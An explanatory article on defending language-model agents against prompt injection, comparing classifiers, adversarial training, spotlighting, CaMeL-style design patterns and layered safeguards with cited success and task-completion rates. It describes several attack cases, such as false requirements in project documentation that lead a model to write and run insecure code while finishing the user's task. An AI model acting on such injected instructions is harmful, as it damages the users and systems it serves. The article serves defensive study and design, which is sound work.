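A prompt-injection classifier is a model, often a small one, that estimates how likely a text is to contain an attack. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software blocks the text. Attack success rates alone are a poor measure of such a defence, because a classifier that blocked everything would reduce the rate to zero, as *Semantic Overlays (2026)* points out.

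*AutoDojo (2026)* measured how PIGuard, a classifier that screened the text reaching DeepSeek-v4-Pro, affected both security and usefulness. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time without a defence, and PIGuard stopped all of them. But the share of tasks the model completed when not under attack fell from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. A program that wrote new attacks still succeeded against PIGuard 8.2 per cent of the time, more often than the fixed attacks had against the undefended model.

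Other safeguards have worked better. Anthropic tested its browser agents against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0 per cent of attacks succeeded without safeguards, 7.6 per cent with the older safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. Anthropic now uses such classifiers, which it calls probes, to inspect tool-call results in many of its products.

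The crudest filter is a list of forbidden phrases. David C advises developers to be wary of such lists, because there are endless ways to reword an attack.

A classifier that looks for instructions can also miss text that contains none, such as a false claim that the attacker wants the model to believe. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence (2026)*, which concerns AI tools that help investigators examine digital evidence, argues that current defences largely miss such claims. It also cites a case in which false claims had little effect. Comments saying that some code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models that reviewed it.

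### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source, with the operator's above the user's and both above anything in a document. They place a conflicting instruction in a low-ranked source and reward the model for ignoring it. They can also use adversarial training, in which they attack the model and train it to resist the attacks that work.

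*SecPO (2026)* used adversarial training on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. The training cut attack success rates by about a factor of ten and made the remaining attacks harder to find. Those that still worked resembled social engineering. In one example, a user asked the model to repair a programming environment, and the project's documentation falsely presented an unrelated, insecure piece of code as a requirement. The model made the repair but also wrote and ran the insecure code.

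In 75 of 140 successful attacks on one benchmark, the model also completed the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong. Attacks like this will be hard to prevent through training, because legitimate documentation also lists steps that a programmer has to carry out. A model that ignored all such steps would be useless for the job.

It is hard to say how much such training reduces a model's usefulness. Meta-SecAlign is a family of models that Meta trained to ignore instructions in data. One published comparison found that the training lowered usefulness from 82.5 to 68.5 per cent. *Semantic Overlays* could not reproduce that drop and measured 79.0 per cent on the same benchmark. On another benchmark, however, Meta-SecAlign scored 78.7 per cent and the unmodified comparison model scored 91.3 per cent.

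A model can also resist an attack and still fail at its task, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt somebody's work. *INFUSE (2026)* reports tests in which attacks on models without added defences succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time on average. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 8.4 per cent of the time, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0 per cent without attacks to 52.6 per cent with them.

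### Marking untrusted text

Software can also mark the parts of a prompt that come from outsiders and tell the model to treat them only as data, a technique called spotlighting. According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Hines and others found in 2024 that spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks from over 50 per cent to below 2 per cent. They also warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it.

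Changing the marks at random for every request makes them much harder to imitate. *Semantic Overlays* attaches the label inside the model instead of writing it into the text, so an attacker can't type it. In the paper's own comparison, no other defence that left the model able to answer had as low an attack success rate.

A model can fail to act on a mark even when nobody can forge it. Like classifiers and training, marking therefore makes successful injections rarer but does not rule them out. The near-zero attack success rates from 2024 also predate the adaptive attacks that broke similar defences.

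### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that the model will sometimes be fooled. They propose that once the model has read untrusted text, the surrounding software should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

In one example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Before reading the calendar, the model writes a short program that fetches today's entries, has a second model tidy them up, and emails the result to the boss's address. Ordinary software then runs the program. The second model reads the calendar but has no tools. Instructions that an outsider has hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, because the program is already written, but they can still change what the email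 says.

CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, tracks where each piece of data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL (2025)* describes how it checks each tool call against a policy. An ordinary rule that lets an assistant send email would also let an injected instruction email out confidential data. CaMeL can block that message because of where its data came from, while allowing others.

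A simpler arrangement would suit the company that screens CVs. A separate model without tools could read each CV and return only a numerical score, and ordinary software would check and sort the scores. A candidate could still trick the model into giving them a high score, but couldn't lower a rival's score or make the system send an email.

These designs can rule out specific harms for every possible prompt, as parameterised queries rule out SQL injection. The guarantee depends on correct policies and on a task that the model can plan before it reads anything untrusted. A request such as "do whatever this email asks" doesn't meet the second condition, because the actions depend on the email's contents. Most of the designs also don't protect a user who unknowingly pastes an attack into their own request.

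Such open-ended requests are also the most vulnerable to attack. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9 per cent of the time when the user specified the task fully.

Defences can make a model much less useful. *The Devil is in the Context (2026)*, a November comparison, generated new test cases because the attacks it had selected from an existing benchmark no longer worked on a recent model, even without a defence. On the new cases, 17.5 per cent of attacks succeeded both with no defence and against the largest Meta-SecAlign model. CaMeL cut the rate to 2.5 per cent but completed only 27.5 per cent of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text, let through 7.5 per cent of attacks and completed 90 per cent of the tasks. A small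 classifier let through the same share of attacks as PromptArmor but completed only 40 per cent of the tasks.

All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor, and chance could easily explain that. The difference in usefulness is much too large to be due to chance.

A June 2026 study, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found a similar trade-off with Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against a policy outside the model. On tasks in a workplace messaging program, 58 per cent of attacks succeeded without Progent. With Progent, 10.8 per cent of standard attacks and 4.2 per cent of adaptive attacks succeeded. But the agent completed 20.8 per cent of these tasks, down from 47.5 per cent, and the defended runs needed about 15 times as many calls to the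 model. According to the study, its single adaptive attack may have been weak, so the low success rate does not prove that the defence is strong.

Some companies ask the user to approve each sensitive action instead. This keeps the agent flexible, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired or overloaded people approve things they shouldn't.

### Repeatable answers as a defence

A company could also remove the randomness from its model's answers, including the small variations that come from processing requests in batches. Engineers could then reproduce a leak that a user reported by sending the same input. They would also need to run a prompt only once to test it or to confirm a repair.

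But if a model's answers were repeatable, a prompt that worked once would work every time, for everyone who sent it in the same context. An attacker would gain nothing by resending a failed prompt but could still search for one that works by rewording it, so repeatability would not make any harm impossible.

A company can get most of the benefit of repeatable answers for its investigations without making answers repeatable for attackers. It can choose a new secret seed for each request and store it with the input. Engineers can then replay an incident exactly if the server also repeats its arithmetic exactly, while an attacker who resends a prompt gets a newly sampled answer. The company's test results would still be inexact, because they would cover only the seeds it had tried.

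### Why layers fail together

Companies usually combine several defences, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose a classifier misses 5 per cent of attacks, and a second check, on the model's actions, also misses 5 per cent. The chance that an attack gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

Suppose two layers of defence each miss 5 per cent of attacks. Out of 10,000 attacks, the first layer misses 500. If the failures are independent, the second layer misses 5 per cent of those, so 25 attacks get through, or 0.25 per cent. But the 500 are not a random selection. They may be unusually subtle, or in a language that neither layer's developers included in training. If the second layer misses 60 per cent of them, 300 get through, or 3 per cent. If it misses all of them, the rate is 5 per cent and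 the second layer has added nothing. Testing the layers separately would not reveal the difference, because each layer's own miss rate is 5 per cent in all three cases.

The difference matters even more when an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts are independent, a 90 per cent chance of success takes 920 attempts at a joint miss rate of 0.25 per cent, but only 76 at 3 per cent.

Results from Anthropic suggest that real layers of defence fail together. In the coding tests with Gray Swan's stronger attacking program, about a fifth of the successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 remained after probes were added, compared with about four-fifths of those on Claude Sonnet 5, which was much more resistant without probes. These fractions are rough, because they compare separate runs. A plausible explanation is that attacks subtle enough to fool Sonnet 5 are also hard for the probes to recognise.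 Multiplying the attack success rate on Sonnet 5 without probes by the fraction of attacks that the probes missed on Opus 5 would have given an estimate of about 4 per cent, but the actual rate with probes was nearly 16 per cent.

Layers are more likely to fail independently if they examine different things. Anthropic's auto mode, the default in its programming tool Claude Code, combines probes on incoming text with a classifier that checks the agent's actions. Anthropic writes that an attack would have to defeat both "independently" to succeed. Having to get past both does not make their failures statistically independent, because an instruction that looks like a normal part of the task, such as the false requirement in the project documentation, could fool both.

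One safeguard can weaken another. In the test with the stronger attacker, Anthropic's classifier for cyberattacks sent about 64 per cent of Claude Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came from those requests, and none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But on Gray Swan's benchmark of competition attacks, the success rate was almost the same whichever model answered. A company therefore has to test its models and safeguards together.

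### Containing the damage or making attacks rare

David C expects some injections to succeed, so he trusts ordinary software that limits the damage by restricting a model's actions more than attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

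The other view is that training and layered filters can make successful attacks rare enough to tolerate, and recent results support it. Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 1.0 per cent after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, compared with 24 to 53 per cent for most other companies' models. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and that repeated attempts increase their risk of detection. Strict containment can also leave an agent unable to do most of its work, and few customers would buy an assistant that completes only a quarter of its tasks.

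Whether an attack is rare enough depends on how many there are and how much harm each can do:

$$\text{expected damage} = \text{attacks} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{damage per success}$$

Suppose a company's assistant receives ten malicious emails a day, and each has a 1 per cent chance of working. About 37 will succeed in a year. If the worst result is a misleading summary, the company may well accept that. If each success could send £100,000 to a thief, even cutting the success rate tenfold would leave about four thefts a year. Ordinary software that allows payments only to approved suppliers would block any payment to a thief's own account, however persuasive the email.

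Containment is therefore the better choice for actions that can do serious harm and are hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and sending out private data. A fixed list of approved suppliers, for example, remains just as effective when an attacker writes a better prompt. The rarity argument relies on success rates from known attackers, and a stronger attacker can raise those rates suddenly, as happened to Opus 5 in the coding tests.

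David C recommends that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level, a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email could then summarise it for the user, but couldn't open the user's other messages or send anything. The stranger might still get it to write a false summary. Restricting the assistant's tools can't prevent that, so the user depends on the model to resist the email's instructions.
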